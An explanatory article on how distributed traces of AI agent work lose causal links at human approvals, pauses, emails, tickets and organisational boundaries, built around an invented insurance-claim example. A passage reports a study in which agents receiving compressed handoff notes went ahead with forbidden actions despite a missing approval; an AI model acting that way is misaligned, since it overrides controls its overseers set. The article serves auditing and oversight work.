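# Broken causal chains in traces of AI work at human handoffs and organisational boundaries

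## How a distributed trace records cause and effect

Distributed tracing records which operations in a computer system triggered which others. One click on a website can start work in dozens of programs, on different machines and sometimes in different companies, and each program keeps its own log. To link these logs, the first program gives the job an identifier and sends it with every request it makes, and the programs that receive those requests pass it on. An engineer can then collect every record with that identifier and arrange the records as a tree, from the first request down to the last database query.

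Engineers now trace AI agents in the same way. An agent here is an AI system that uses a language model to plan, call tools and act over several steps. Its work tends to leave the software, such as when a person approves a payment, somebody reads out a figure over the telephone, or another firm does the next step on its own computers. Often no identifier is passed on at these points, which leaves a gap in the tree. A gap is a place where one event led to another but no record connects the two, and the connected pieces on either side are called fragments. Where gaps appear depends on how software records the connections between events.

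### Spans and traces

A trace is made up of spans, each of which records one operation. Most current tools follow the formats of OpenTelemetry, an open-source project. An OpenTelemetry span has a name, a start and end time, and a set of attributes (named values such as the web address requested). It also has its own identifier, the identifier of its trace and, unless it is the first span, the identifier of its parent, which is the span that caused it.

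OpenTelemetry's *Traces* gives a sample with three spans that share one trace identifier. The first, "hello", has the identifier 051581bf3cb55c13 and no parent, which makes it the root. The other two, "hello-greetings" and "hello-salutations", both list that identifier as their parent. A viewing tool rebuilds the structure from these identifiers alone, by gathering the spans with the same trace identifier and drawing a line from each one to its parent. OpenTelemetry's *Overview* defines a trace as a directed acyclic graph of spans, meaning that the lines have a direction and never loop back. Since each span names at most one parent, the graph is normally a tree.

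The shape of the tree doesn't depend on clock times. In the three-span sample, "hello-greetings" ends four hours after its parent, although everything else happens within a thousandth of a second. This is almost certainly a typo in the documentation, and it doesn't change the tree.

### One header, followed through two services

For the tree to form, each program has to learn the identifier of the span that called it. The World Wide Web Consortium, the body that sets standards for the web, fixed the format for passing it on. W3C's *Trace Context* (2021) defines a header, a line of metadata that goes ahead of a web request, with the name "traceparent". Its value is 55 characters long:

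`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-b7ad6b7169203331-01`

Hyphens separate four fields, all in hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f).

| Field | Value here | Length | What it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| version | 00 | 2 digits | the version of the format |
| trace-id | 0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c | 32 digits | the identifier of the whole trace |
| parent-id | b7ad6b7169203331 | 16 digits | the identifier of the sender's current span |
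| trace-flags | 01 | 2 digits | options; 01 means that the sender may have recorded this request |

The third name confuses people. From the sender's side, "parent-id" is the sender's own span. It becomes the parent only when the message arrives.

W3C follows this header through services that use two imaginary tracing products, Congo and Rojo. A first service, traced with Congo, sends the header above. A second service, traced with Rojo, reads it and opens a span of its own with the identifier 00f067aa0ba902b7, whose parent is b7ad6b7169203331. When the second service makes a request of its own, the header it sends reads:

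`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The trace-id is the same, and the parent-id is new. A third service would put its own value in the parent-id field (b9c7c989f97918e1 in W3C's example) and keep the same trace-id. A companion header, "tracestate", lets each tracing product pass its own data through services traced by another product, and holds up to 32 entries.

No service in this chain ever holds the tree. Each one records its own span and the identifier that came in, and the tree appears later, when a tracing system brings the spans together. A service therefore has no way to notice that a connection is missing. If a request arrives without a traceparent header, the standard's processing model has the service create a new trace-id and carry on. The same happens if the header arrives garbled. Neither case raises an alarm. The outcome is two tidy traces, each with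 its own root, and nothing in either one to mark them as halves of the same job. (Some firms restart traces at their borders on purpose, for privacy and security.)

### Links, baggage and sampling

Some work does not fit a tree. One program may process a batch of items from fifty different requests, so its span has fifty causes and no single parent. Or a request may queue a job that runs an hour later in its own trace. OpenTelemetry handles these cases with span links. A span link is a reference from one span to another that is not its parent, often in a different trace. For the queued job, a link would join the last span of the first trace to the first span of the second. But the program that writes the link needs the earlier span's identifiers, so something must still carry them to where the later work begins.

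Baggage is a set of name-value pairs that travels with the request alongside the trace identifiers. W3C's *Propagation format for distributed context* describes its contents as application-defined properties and keeps them separate from the trace context, the pair of identifiers that the tree depends on. An insurer might send a claim number as baggage so that every downstream program could add it to its own spans. Baggage can label spans in this way, but it doesn't create links between them, and it travels only as far as the request does.

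Then there is the matter of which traces survive. Recording every request gets expensive at high volume, so many systems keep only a sample. W3C warns that if each component makes its own random choice, the data in all traces will be fragmented. The last digit of the traceparent header helps to prevent this, because it tells the receiver what the sender chose. OpenTelemetry's *Sampling* describes two methods:

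- Head sampling decides at the outset, usually by a calculation on the trace-id with a fixed share such as 5%. Every service that makes the same calculation on the same trace-id gets the same answer, so traces survive or vanish whole. A draft second version of the W3C standard supports this with a new flag, which, as OpenTelemetry explains, requires 56 bits of the trace-id to be sufficiently random.
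- Tail sampling waits until most of the spans are in and then applies rules, such as keeping every trace that contains an error.

Sampling works well for statistics, since 1% of a busy system's traces, or fewer, is often enough. But at a 1% rate, there is a 99% chance that the trace an investigator needs for one particular event was not kept. A rule that keeps traces with errors also won't select one in which every program worked correctly but the outcome was wrong. OpenTelemetry suggests that sampling may be the wrong choice for systems with little traffic, or where regulation forbids dropping data. An agent that handles insurance claims probably meets the first condition and may well meet the second.

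### What the method takes for granted

OpenTelemetry's *Context propagation* describes the mechanism in two steps. The sender injects the identifiers into a "carrier", such as the headers of a web request. The receiver extracts them, uses them for its own span, and injects new ones into whatever it sends next. Libraries usually do both steps, so most programmers never handle the identifiers.

Distributed tracing assumes that the same piece of software handles the incoming request and sends the outgoing one, and that it can link the two. This assumption is easy to miss because ordinary web software nearly always meets it. The message also needs somewhere to put an identifier, which in a web request is the headers. For other kinds of message, OpenTelemetry advises developers to find a place that can store metadata and to make sure that the receiving side extracts the identifiers before it processes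 the data.

Fabio Massimo Ercoli of Red Hat, an American software company, described in April 2026 what propagation involves for an AI agent that handles IT requests from employees. A message from the chat program Slack reaches one service, which forwards it to a second. The second publishes an event, a third routes the event to the agent, and the agent may then query a knowledge base, call outside tools or ask a language model for its next step. The answer goes back to Slack by a similar route. Without propagation, Ercoli writes, each service produces isolated spans, so an engineer can see the individual operations but not which one triggered which. With it, all the operations appear under one trace identifier. Even in this all-software system, one connection, from the model server to the tool servers, needed hand-written code to pass the identifier.

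A person in the middle of the chain meets none of these conditions. When someone reads a message on a screen and makes a phone call because of it, the first message causes the second. But nothing extracts an identifier from the screen, and speech has no header in which to pass one on.

### Possible influence

The theory behind all this is older than the web. Lamport (1978), in *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System*, asked what it means for one event to come before another when they occur on different computers whose clocks may disagree. The answer was a relation called "happened before", written a → b, with three rules:

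1. If a and b occur in the same process (a single running program) and a comes first, then a → b.
2. If a is the sending of a message and b is its receipt, then a → b.
3. If a → b and b → c, then a → c.

If neither a → b nor b → a holds, the two events are concurrent, whatever the clocks showed. The ordering is partial because concurrent events have no order between them. Lamport later traced the idea to special relativity, in which one event precedes another if and only if the first "can causally affect" the second.

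The relation marks possible influence, meaning that information could have flowed along a path between the events. It does not establish that the information made any difference.

A trace records part of this relation. Each line from parent to child corresponds to the second rule, since the parent sent a request and the child's work began when it was received. The line shows that one operation started another, but not whether the contents of the first affected the outcome of the second. A trace also omits much of what the first rule covers. Suppose a program queries a database and then, based on the answer, writes to a file. The query happened before the write and may have determined what was written, but the two spans are siblings under one parent, with no line between them. A reader has to infer the influence from their times and contents.

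Lamport's relation is most useful for ruling causes out. If no chain of messages leads from a to b, then a did not cause b. Nobody can safely draw that conclusion from a trace, because it holds only the messages that software recorded. Lamport's paper gives an example in which a person issues a request on one computer and then telephones a friend in another city, who issues a second request on another machine. The system may place the second request before the first, because the call took place outside it. One remedy in the paper relies on people to carry the identifier themselves. The caller gives the friend the first request's timestamp, and the friend enters it with the second request.

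### What an agent's trace contains

OpenTelemetry's conventions for AI systems give standard names to an agent's operations. OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* shows a coding assistant's trace that uses these names. The top span, `invoke_agent`, covers the agent's whole run. Each call to the language model has a `chat` span beneath it, and each use of a tool, such as a search or a database query, has an `execute_tool` span.

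The attributes are mostly operational. According to OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, an `invoke_agent` span can hold the agent's name and version, the requested model, the number of input and output tokens (the fragments of words that models process) and a conversation identifier. A `chat` span also records why the model stopped, for instance because it had finished or had requested a tool.

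OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends that software not capture a model's instructions, inputs and outputs by default, because it treats them as sensitive and often large. It recommends recording the name of each tool and an identifier for each call, but makes recording the arguments passed to the tool and the result it returned opt-in. With the default settings, the trace of a payment would show that the agent used the payment tool, when and for how long, but not the amount.

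The defaults also weaken the causal record. `chat` and `execute_tool` spans are siblings, so the tree doesn't directly link the model's decision to the action that followed. The tool call's identifier can link them because it also appears in the model's messages, but only if the developer has chosen to record those messages.

These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry's *Generative AI semantic conventions* page has a notice that they have moved to their own repository, which marks them as "Development", according to TrueFoundry's vendor guide *opentelemetry genai semantic conventions*. Newer entries include `plan` and `invoke_workflow`, which, like the older ones, name things that software does.

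### An invented insurance claim

The following case is invented. It is small enough to follow in full, and it contains both kinds of boundary, human and organisational.

A driver emails an insurer about a damaged car. The insurer's mail intake program passes the message to an AI agent, which looks up the driver's policy in a database and opens a ticket (a task record in a shared work system) to ask for a repair price. An adjuster, the employee who assesses claims, picks up the ticket and calls the garage. The garage quotes 4,900, but the adjuster types 9,400. Later the adjuster approves the payout, and the agent instructs an outside payment firm to pay 9,400.

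| Link | From and to | How it passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mail intake to agent | software request |
| 2 | Agent to policy database | software request |
| 3 | Agent to ticketing system | software request |
| 4 | Garage to adjuster to ticket | telephone call, then typing |
| 5 | Adjuster to agent | a person's approval |
| 6 | Agent to outside payment firm | software request to another company |

Links 4 and 5 run through a person, and both involve a handoff, where responsibility for a piece of work passes from one person, agent or organisation to another. Link 6 is a software link, but it crosses an organisational boundary, beyond which another organisation owns the systems and their records. The telephone call also crosses one, since the garage keeps its own records.

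Suppose the insurer uses OpenTelemetry throughout its own systems, keeps every trace and has switched on the recording of tool arguments. An investigator who opens the payment span will find the amount, 9,400, and no error, because the payment went through as instructed. The ticket also has 9,400. The garage's quote of 4,900 happened before the payment in Lamport's sense, since a call, some typing, an approval and a request connect the two, but the figure 4,900 appears in none of the insurer's systems.

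## How a human approval splits the record of an agent's work

Approving the payout takes the adjuster a few seconds, but the agent may wait days for the approval. Keeping its program running all that time would be wasteful, and a crash would lose its progress. Current agent frameworks therefore let the program save its state and stop, then resume from that state once the person has answered. The resumed work often runs in a different process on a different machine.

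### From the pause to the resumption

OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop* documents the procedure for the company's Agents SDK, a toolkit for building agents. In the insurance claim, it would go like this:

1. The insurer's developer marks the payment tool as one that needs approval.
2. The language model asks for a payment of 9,400. The SDK finds no stored decision for this call, so it records a pending approval and doesn't run the tool.
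3. The run pauses and gives the application a list of everything that awaits approval.
4. The application converts the run's state to text and saves it in a file or database. The process can now shut down.
5. The application notifies the adjuster, for instance by email. How it does so is up to the developer.
6. Three days later, the adjuster opens a page and clicks "approve".
7. Some process loads the saved text, marks the payment as approved and runs the agent from where it stopped. The tool executes and the money goes out.

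The work in step 7 has two causes, the paused run and the adjuster's click. The run arrives as saved text and the click as a web request. Either can carry trace context if the developer has arranged for it. If neither does, the new process starts a new trace, as it would for any request without a traceparent header. If both do, the first span after the pause can still have only one parent, so it can continue either the agent's trace or the approval page's trace, and it needs a span link to refer to the other.

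The same pattern is spreading to the tools that agents call. The Agentic AI Foundation describes a design in which a tool server that needs a person's input returns its state to the client and closes the connection. The client collects the answer and repeats the call, sending the state back with it, and any copy of the server can finish the job. The repeated call has a new request identifier, so only the returned state connects it to the first call. An investigator who matched calls by request identifier would find two separate calls.

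### The Dapr case

Long workflows can lose their trace context even when no person is involved. Dapr, an open-source runtime for distributed applications, had this problem, and OpenTelemetry's *Improving Async Workflow Observability in Dapr* (January 2026) describes the fix.

Dapr's workflow engine runs in a "sidecar", a helper process beside the application. The engine decides which step comes next, and the application runs the code for each step, called an activity. The two communicate over a single connection that stays open. Each ordinary web request has its own headers, but the application sends headers on this connection only when opening it, long before any particular activity begins, as the software company Dash0 explains. There was therefore nowhere to put a separate traceparent for each activity.

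The engine's spans had the right context, but the activities received none, so when an activity called another service, that call began a new trace. In Jaeger, a program for viewing traces, a single workflow appeared as several traces: one for the incoming request, one for the engine, and one for each activity's outgoing calls.

Contributors fixed this by writing the traceparent and tracestate values into the activity messages. They also changed Dapr's Java library to read the values and restore them before the activity's code runs. The library has to restore them because it receives a message on one thread (a line of execution within a program) and runs the activity on another, while OpenTelemetry's automatic tracing for Java mostly looks for context on the current thread. After these changes, Jaeger displayed a single trace, with the request at the top, the engine below it and each activity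 nested under the engine.

This was a favourable case because the contributors could change the software at both ends of the connection, but it still took coordinated work in several code repositories. The repair also covers only one direction, from the engine out to the activities. Dapr workflows can pause for an outside signal, such as an approval, which travels into the engine. The contributors left open whether to use span links for some of these delayed relationships.

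### Limits on spans, sampling and storage

Even if the trace context survives the wait, the tracing system may be unable to use it. Temporal's *OpenTelemetry v2 integration* explains that a standard tracer sends off a span only when it completes. If the process shuts down at step 4, the span covering the agent's whole run is still open and never reaches the tracing system, so the finished spans beneath it refer to a parent that doesn't exist. If the process stays alive, the viewer will still show those spans without a parent for three days. The developer can instead end the span at the pause, but then its duration leaves out the wait. One of Temporal's tracing interfaces for Python can't keep a span open inside a workflow at all, because it can only create a span and end it at once.

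Tail sampling, which picks the traces to keep after most of their spans have arrived, works on a much shorter timescale than people do. Grafana's *otelcol.processor.tail_sampling*, which wraps an OpenTelemetry component, waits 30 seconds by default, counted from a trace's first span. In a GitHub issue about the OpenTelemetry component (Liubey, 2023), a maintainer confirmed that it evaluates late spans separately, "which means that traces can indeed be broken". Suppose the insurer keeps every trace with an error and 1% of the rest, and the policy lookup failed once on Monday before it worked. The system keeps Monday's spans, but Thursday's spans, including the payment, contain no error and have a 1% chance of being kept. The insurer could set a longer wait, but the component would then have to hold the spans of every open claim for days.

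Head sampling works better as long as the resumed run keeps its trace-id. If the run gets a new trace-id, each half is sampled separately. At a 5% rate, both halves would be kept for about one claim in 400.

The last limit is how long the tracing service keeps a trace open and how long it stores it. AWS Fundamentals' *AWS X-Ray Service Limits* says that X-Ray, Amazon's tracing service, keeps traces for a fixed 30 days. Flexera's *Tips for Using AWS X-Ray Traces for Long-Running Requests*, an older engineering post, reports that a trace can stay open for seven days, but that the service may close a slow trace sooner and reject the remaining updates. An adjuster returning from a two-week holiday would be too late to have their decision added to the trace. An auditor checking claims at the end of the year would still have the ticket and the payment, but any trace more than 30 days old would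 be gone.

### Same trace or new trace

Frameworks handle resumed runs differently. Temporal, a platform for long-running workflows, is designed to keep a resumed run in the same trace. It recovers from a stop by rerunning the workflow's code from the beginning against a stored history of events. During this rerun, an ordinary tracer would create every span a second time with a new random identifier. Temporal's tracing plugin derives each identifier from the workflow, so a repeated span gets the same one, and it skips spans that have already been sent. The plugin keeps the trace context in headers in the stored history, where a different machine can read it days later. Temporal warns that without the plugin, long runs across several machines can "scatter a trace into disconnected fragments". It describes the plugin's Go version as a pre-release.

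The approval itself is harder to place. Langfuse, an open-source tracing product, publishes an example in which a Temporal workflow classifies a customer's complaint, waits for a person's approval and then drafts a reply. In outline, its trace looks like this:

```
ticket triage
├── workflow run
│   ├── classify complaint, look up account
│   └── draft reply
└── approval
```

The approval released the draft, but it is on a separate branch of the trace, with no link to the draft. The two share a trace only because one demonstration program starts the workflow and plays the human, under a single top span. In a real deployment, the human's click would come from another program, so the approval would probably be recorded in that program's trace. An investigator could still match the two traces by the workflow identifier that every Temporal span includes. Signals, another way to send a message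 to a running workflow, have been less reliable at carrying trace context. In *Signals don't support context propogation*, a post on Temporal's forum, a user reported that signals did not carry it, although starting a workflow did.

LangGraph, an agent framework from LangChain, tends to start a new trace when a program resumes after a pause, and links it to the earlier one with a shared identifier. The program saves a checkpoint when it pauses. To resume it, the developer calls it again with the person's answer and the same `thread_id`, which LangChain's *Human in the loop* notes can happen later or in a different process. *Observability Concepts (LangSmith)* describes a thread in LangSmith, LangChain's tracing product, as a sequence of traces, one per turn. Other tracing tools have had to add continuity themselves. In April 2026, *fix(langchain): preserve LangGraph control flow traces* (hassiebp,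 2026) proposed changing one tool so that it would continue a trace across a pause and stop recording LangGraph's control-flow exceptions, which include its pauses, as errors.

OpenAI's SDK appears to aim to keep the work before and after an approval in the same trace. OpenAI's *Running agents* advises treating an approval as a paused run rather than a new turn. The code that defines the saved state also refers to the SDK's types for traces and spans, so the state probably carries the trace with it. By default, though, the saved state omits the key for sending traces to avoid storing secrets, so the resuming process has to get a key elsewhere before it can send its spans.

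A shared thread identifier groups the two halves of the record, but it is weaker than a shared trace. A thread may contain several pauses, and the identifier doesn't show which answer allowed which action. AG-UI, a protocol that connects agents to user interfaces, addresses this by requiring each resumption to specify the interruption it answers. When several interruptions are open at once, LangChain likewise has developers match answers to them by identifier.

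### What the approval record contains

An unbroken trace would show that an approval took place, but an investigator also needs to know what the person approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of a log entry that reads "Alice approved", which doesn't identify the item she reviewed, the path the agent then took or the version of the policy that applied. The paper argues that this mattered less before agents. The person who approved a code change on GitHub typically held the login that carried it out, so the login tied the approval to the action. Now the agent may hold the login while the person reviews the change somewhere else.

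Langfuse's example is only for teaching, but developers copy such examples. Its approval has two fields, one for yes or no and one for the reviewer's name. The program that submits the approval fills in the name, and the workflow checks only that a name is present. Neither field identifies what the reviewer approved. This matters because the language model drafts the reply after the approval, so the reviewer can't have read it. In the sample run, the draft promises the customer a full refund within three to five business days. Anyone who found that promise in the same trace as a positive approval could easily conclude that a person had agreed to it.

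The OpenAI example ties the approval to a particular tool call. It displays the agent's name, the tool and the arguments, and prompts for a yes or no, but it does not record who typed the answer. The SDK also has an option to keep a tool approved for the rest of the run. If the adjuster's page used that option, approving 9,400 would also approve any later payment in the same run, whatever the amount. For some types of tool, the developer's code can approve a call without a pause, so a call may be approved without a person being involved.

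*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, sets out a fuller record.

| | Langfuse's example | OpenAI's example | *AOS* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approved | a name from the calling program | no | identity and authority |
| Which exact action | no | tool and arguments | hashes of inputs and outputs, for high-risk operations |
| What was on the screen | no | no separate record | the information presented |
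| How long the person looked | no | no | no, only the time of the decision |
| What the person changed | no | no | any modifications |

A hash is a short code computed from some content, and it changes if the content changes. It can prove that a document is the one the approver saw, but someone has to keep the document too.

None of the three columns includes viewing time. *Telemetry in callback for human interrupts*, a thread on LangChain's forum, advises developers who want to measure the delay in LangGraph to record when the agent pauses and when it resumes, then subtract. The result is how long the agent waited. A three-day wait may include only four seconds of reading, and only the approval page could record when the adjuster opened the item and when they clicked.

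Then there is the matter of who keeps the record. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent often records its own approvals. If nobody else records them, the log could look the same whether or not a person had approved anything, so it can't serve as proof. One policy in the paper requires a prior grant from the user that names the recipient of a message and gives the hash of its attachment. (A signature on the grant would let another firm check it as well.)

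Some designs build the approval into the action. *Guarded Commits* proposes a ledger whose entries software can add but not remove. Just before the action runs, a component compares it with the approval in the ledger and blocks it if the two don't match. *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin* (2026), a design for an assistant in an electricity grid's control room, uses single approval tokens. The operator confirms with a separate action rather than in the chat. The system logs the use of the token and the completion of the call as two events, so an investigator could find an action that someone approved but that never finished. For the most serious actions, *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) also requires a named approver and a written justification. Of all these details, only the justification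 records the person's reasons.

### No standard field for approvals

Developers who want to record a human approval in a trace have to invent their own names for it. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists the attributes for generative AI as they stood when the project moved them to their own repository in 2026. It includes 50 attributes, such as the model's temperature setting and the number of cached tokens, and nine named operations, but none for an approval, an approver or a human decision. The new repository had no official release as of 21 August 2026, according to *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026). Wang's list of current operations adds some for planning and memory, but none for approval.

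TinyFish, a technology company, argues that the conventions are written for readers who are looking for bugs. A developer wants to know which version of the agent ran and what its tools returned, while an auditor wants to know who authorised the agent and whether it stayed within its limits. The conventions have no attribute that connects an approval to the action it authorised. That seems right, although each tool call has an identifier. A firm could add its own approval attribute that refers to this identifier, but another firm's tools wouldn't be able to interpret it.

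At least two people have proposed additions. In March 2026, *OTEP* (thegoo, 2026) proposed a set of conventions for agents, including a `human.override` span for cases where a person modifies or overrides an agent's output. This span wouldn't fit the adjuster, who didn't override anything. A reviewer replied that most of the proposal either existed already or was under discussion elsewhere. The maintainers closed it on 1 April and invited the author to continue with the group that works on the AI conventions. *Proposal* (slovingu8688-beep) suggested an event to record that a system had considered an action and deliberately not taken it. This would cover refusals better than approvals, and the proposal's status on GitHub is "Need triage".

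### The approval of 9,400

Suppose the insurer solves all of these problems. The resumed run stays in the original trace, the insurer stores every span for years, and the approval record has every field in the table. In that record, the investigator finds the adjuster's name and authority to approve claims of this size, a payment of 9,400 to the driver, a copy of the screen, the time of the click and no modifications. The software confirmed that the payment matched the approval before it released the money.

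All of this is accurate, but the 9,400 on the screen came from the adjuster's own typing error, and the approval page had no other figure to compare it with. The investigator might be suspicious of a four-second viewing time, but couldn't work out the right amount from it. The record also wouldn't include anything the adjuster had said to a colleague about the claim beforehand. The investigator would have to ask the garage to find the correct figure, 4,900.

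## What is lost when work passes through email, tickets and conversation

The approval page is part of the insurer's software, so a developer can add fields to it. But much of the other work on a claim goes through email, tickets and conversation. Email and ticketing systems keep their own records, which follow different rules from a trace, and conversation often leaves no record.

### Email

Email has had something like parent identifiers for decades. RFC 5322, the standard for the format of internet messages, defines three headers for the purpose. "Message-ID" holds the message's unique identifier. When someone replies, their mail program copies that identifier into the reply's "In-Reply-To" header and adds it to the end of the "References" header, which lists the earlier messages in the conversation.

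Suppose the driver's first email has the identifier A. The agent replies with message B, which asks for photographs, and the driver answers with message C. Message C has B in its In-Reply-To header and both A and B in its References header. A mail program can use these headers to draw the conversation as a tree, much as a trace viewer does with spans. If someone deletes B, C's References header still connects it to A.

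These headers link messages to one another, but not to the work people do in between. After reading C, the adjuster might look up the policy, ask a colleague about the car and write back two days later. The headers would show an investigator that the adjuster's email was a reply to C, but not that the adjuster had looked up the policy or asked a colleague.

Even the links between messages depend on people's habits. If the adjuster starts a new email instead of pressing "reply", the message has no In-Reply-To header, and perhaps only a similar subject line connects it to the earlier ones. An email can also answer several others at once. RFC 5322 allows In-Reply-To to list more than one parent but discourages a References header for such a reply, because some programs treat every message as having a single parent. In practice, people press "reply" on one message, so the mail program records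 only that message as the parent.

### Tickets

A ticket has a number that everyone who works on it can quote. Most ticketing systems also record the time of each change, the person who made it, the field, and its old and new values. For the insurance claim, one line of that history might show that the adjuster changed the repair price from blank to 9,400 at 14:12 on Tuesday. The line is accurate, but it leaves out the telephone call and the garage because the form had no field for the source of the price.

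Aranda and Venolia (2009), in *The Secret Life of Bugs*, measured how much such records leave out. They studied ten bugs (software faults) that teams at Microsoft had recently marked as closed in the company's bug databases. They picked nine at random and got the tenth from customer support. For each bug, they started from the database record and worked backwards, interviewing the people it mentioned, collecting the emails and documents those people pointed to, and contacting anyone new who turned up. They interviewed 26 people in all. They also kept a separate history of each bug for each level of effort, to see what each level added. These are the numbers of events they could list, with the ten cases added together:

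| What they used | Events, all ten bugs | Events, largest case |
|---|---|---|
| The bug record, analysed by software | 103 | 17 |
| Also emails and other electronic records, analysed by software | 315 | 78 |
| Also a person's close reading of all these records | 519 | 149 |
| Also interviews | 617 | 220 |

The bug record alone held about one in six events. Interviews added 98 events, but 93 of them came from two bugs. For the other eight bugs, someone who read all the electronic records closely could list nearly every event the researchers found.

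A list of events may do little to explain them. The bug records were wrong or misleading in seven of the ten cases and incomplete in all of them. Even when the researchers used every electronic record they could find, the histories omitted important details in all but one case. Questions that began with "why" were the hardest to answer from the records. In one case, a developer added hundreds of lines of code shortly after someone found the bug, having copied them from the code of a previous employer that Microsoft had since bought. In another, a group decided not to fix a bug. At the time, the team was holding daily in-person meetings, where most bugs were discussed for a minute or less.

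Aranda and Venolia also surveyed Microsoft staff about the last bug each had helped to resolve. When the fix involved a code change, 23% of the bug records had no link to it. The root cause was missing, incomplete or inaccurate in 26% of records, and the corrective action was in 35%. The bug's official owner was leading the work in only 34% of cases and was not involved in 11%. Only 110 of the 1,500 people invited responded, so these percentages are rough. Since 2009, development tools have automated some of the links between bug records and code changes, but a person still has to write down the reason for a decision.

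A ticket number connects a ticket to other records only if someone enters it in them. Researchers usually match bug reports to code changes by looking for bug numbers in the notes that programmers write with each change. To find out what this method misses when programmers leave the number out, Bachmann and colleagues had a core developer of the Apache web server go through all 493 changes from a six-week period and identify the ones that fixed bugs (*The Missing Links*, 2010). They found serious problems in the data. Some of the same researchers reported in other work that 54% of fixed bugs had no such link.

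Apache had missing links even though it is an open-source project. Aranda and Venolia had suggested that such projects might have better records because their contributors communicate mostly in writing. The existing links may also be a biased sample. If careful employees enter ticket numbers and hurried ones don't, an investigator who follows the links will mostly see the careful work. Statistical methods can recover some of the missing links.

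### Conversation

Workplace chat programs keep messages and replies unless the firm has set them to delete old ones. A telephone call leaves a record of the two numbers, the time and the duration, but not of what was said unless somebody recorded it. A conversation in a corridor usually leaves no record.

People often prefer to talk when the stakes are high. *Handoff strategies in settings with high consequences for failure* (Patterson, Roth and colleagues, 2004) re-examines observations from four workplaces: space shuttle mission control, nuclear power plants in Canada, a railway dispatch centre in the United States and an ambulance dispatch centre in Toronto. In every handoff observed, the outgoing person spoke to the incoming one face to face, and the incoming person could ask questions. Handoffs typically took between one and fifteen minutes, depending on the workplace.

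In mission control, the outgoing controller wrote a one-paragraph summary of the shift in a log, then talked with the incoming controller for about ten minutes. The conversation covered things that a paragraph could easily leave out. Across 16 of these handoffs, the staff asked 75 questions. Most were meant to start a topic, get more detail or confirm that the listener had understood, but eight were attempts to catch errors, such as "Do you know that for sure?" Controllers also passed on their team's position on plans that might change. For example, one thought that a power unit with a hydraulic leak should be off during the shuttle's return to Earth. Knowing this, the next controller could defend the recommendation if someone reopened the question.

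Some written information also stayed out of the official record. Staff made notes on forms and left them at the desk for the next person, because they didn't consider the contents important enough for the record. At the ambulance centre, for instance, staff noted which crews were on a meal break.

The paper is limited as evidence because the observers had collected most of the material for other purposes and nobody measured whether any of the handoff methods prevented mistakes. But it shows that staff in these workplaces relied on talk even where they had logs and automatic displays. An investigator with only the logs would miss most of that talk.

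Leaving something out of a handoff can do serious harm. Patterson and colleagues cite the case of Willie King, a patient in Tampa whose surgeon amputated the wrong leg in 1995. A clerk had entered the wrong leg in the records. One contributing factor was that a nurse didn't mention the error when handing over to a colleague.

Freight brokers, which find trucks to carry other companies' goods, have started to use AI agents that negotiate prices with trucking firms by phone and email. The broker can save a transcript of each call and attach it to the agent's trace, so its side of the negotiation may be better recorded than in a call between two people. But the transcript doesn't show how the trucking firm reached its decision. A dispatcher there might check with a driver or compare a rival offer before accepting, and the transcript would contain only the acceptance.

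### Handoffs between agents and people

When an agent passes a case to a person, it can send everything it has recorded. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) describes how three commercial products do this. Microsoft's Copilot Studio transfers the conversation history and relevant variables, and Salesforce's Agentforce keeps the whole history in the same email thread. With Intercom's Fin, a workflow can add an AI-written summary for the person who takes over. The paper found no evidence, for any of the three, that anyone checks whether the person has understood the case. An investigator could therefore have a trace of everything the agent sent and still not know what the person understood.

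Summaries can also make a requirement seem optional. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in handoffs from one agent to another. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that nobody has given the security approval needed to send a document outside the company. The handoff note mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the document anyway.

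The researchers ran 1,296 trials with six model configurations. In every trial, the first agent correctly identified an obstacle. When the researchers passed its finding on directly, the obstacle always remained a reason to stop. After a simulated chain of compressed summaries, it was no longer presented as a reason to stop in 97.2% of the handoff notes, and the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 31.9% of trials. When the problem was left for someone else to deal with, fewer notes (76.7%) lost the requirement to stop, but the receiving agent chose a forbidden action in 60.8% of trials.

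These office tasks were artificial and no people took part, but a person who relies on an agent's summary could be misled in the same way. An investigator who searched the insurer's records for "confirm price" might find the phrase in every note, even though its meaning had changed from a condition for payment to a reminder.

A record of the finished work is also a poor substitute for a record of how it was done. *Handoff Debt* (2026) tested coding agents that took over an interrupted task. Some received only the files as the earlier agent had left them, and had to work out what it had changed, tested and observed. Others also received its trace or notes. In one set of reruns, which used Qwen models for both the earlier and later agents, the extra context cut the median number of steps by 43–59%. It had less effect on how many tasks the agents solved. An adjuster who takes over a colleague's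 half-finished claim is in a similar position to the agents that received only the files, because the ticket shows the current values but not what the colleague had tried.

*Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (Bishop, Stull and colleagues, 2026) compares a software log with a person's written handoff report. Thirteen university students played a game in which they fetched items and carried messages for five patients in a hospital-like building. The game stopped after ten minutes, with tasks unfinished, and each student had five minutes to write a report for a successor. The game logged movements, meetings and items, but not what the characters said or what the player was planning.

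The researchers then estimated how much searching each type of report would save a successor. Reports that combined the log with the student's account saved more than reports based on either alone. The students' accounts also contained much advice on strategy, which this measure didn't count.

The students' accounts added useful facts but also some errors. On a combined score that counts missing information once and false information three times (lower is better), the median was 1,151 for the students' own reports, 370 for the combined reports and 275 for reports based on the log alone. The researchers treat this score as descriptive only. They also note that adding the person's account may help less outside the game, since they deliberately kept all dialogue out of the log. Nobody took over the game, so the savings are estimates.

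### Why a person's action has no single parent

Even a firm that recorded every email, ticket and call would have trouble placing a person in a trace. A web service's software keeps track of which request it is handling, but a person handles many things at once and keeps no such record. On the day the adjuster enters the repair price, they may have read forty emails, looked at photographs of the damage and talked to two colleagues. They might also remember a similar car from three weeks earlier that cost 9,000 to repair, which would make 9,400 look normal. Any of these could have affected the figure, and the adjuster wouldn't normally note which ones did.
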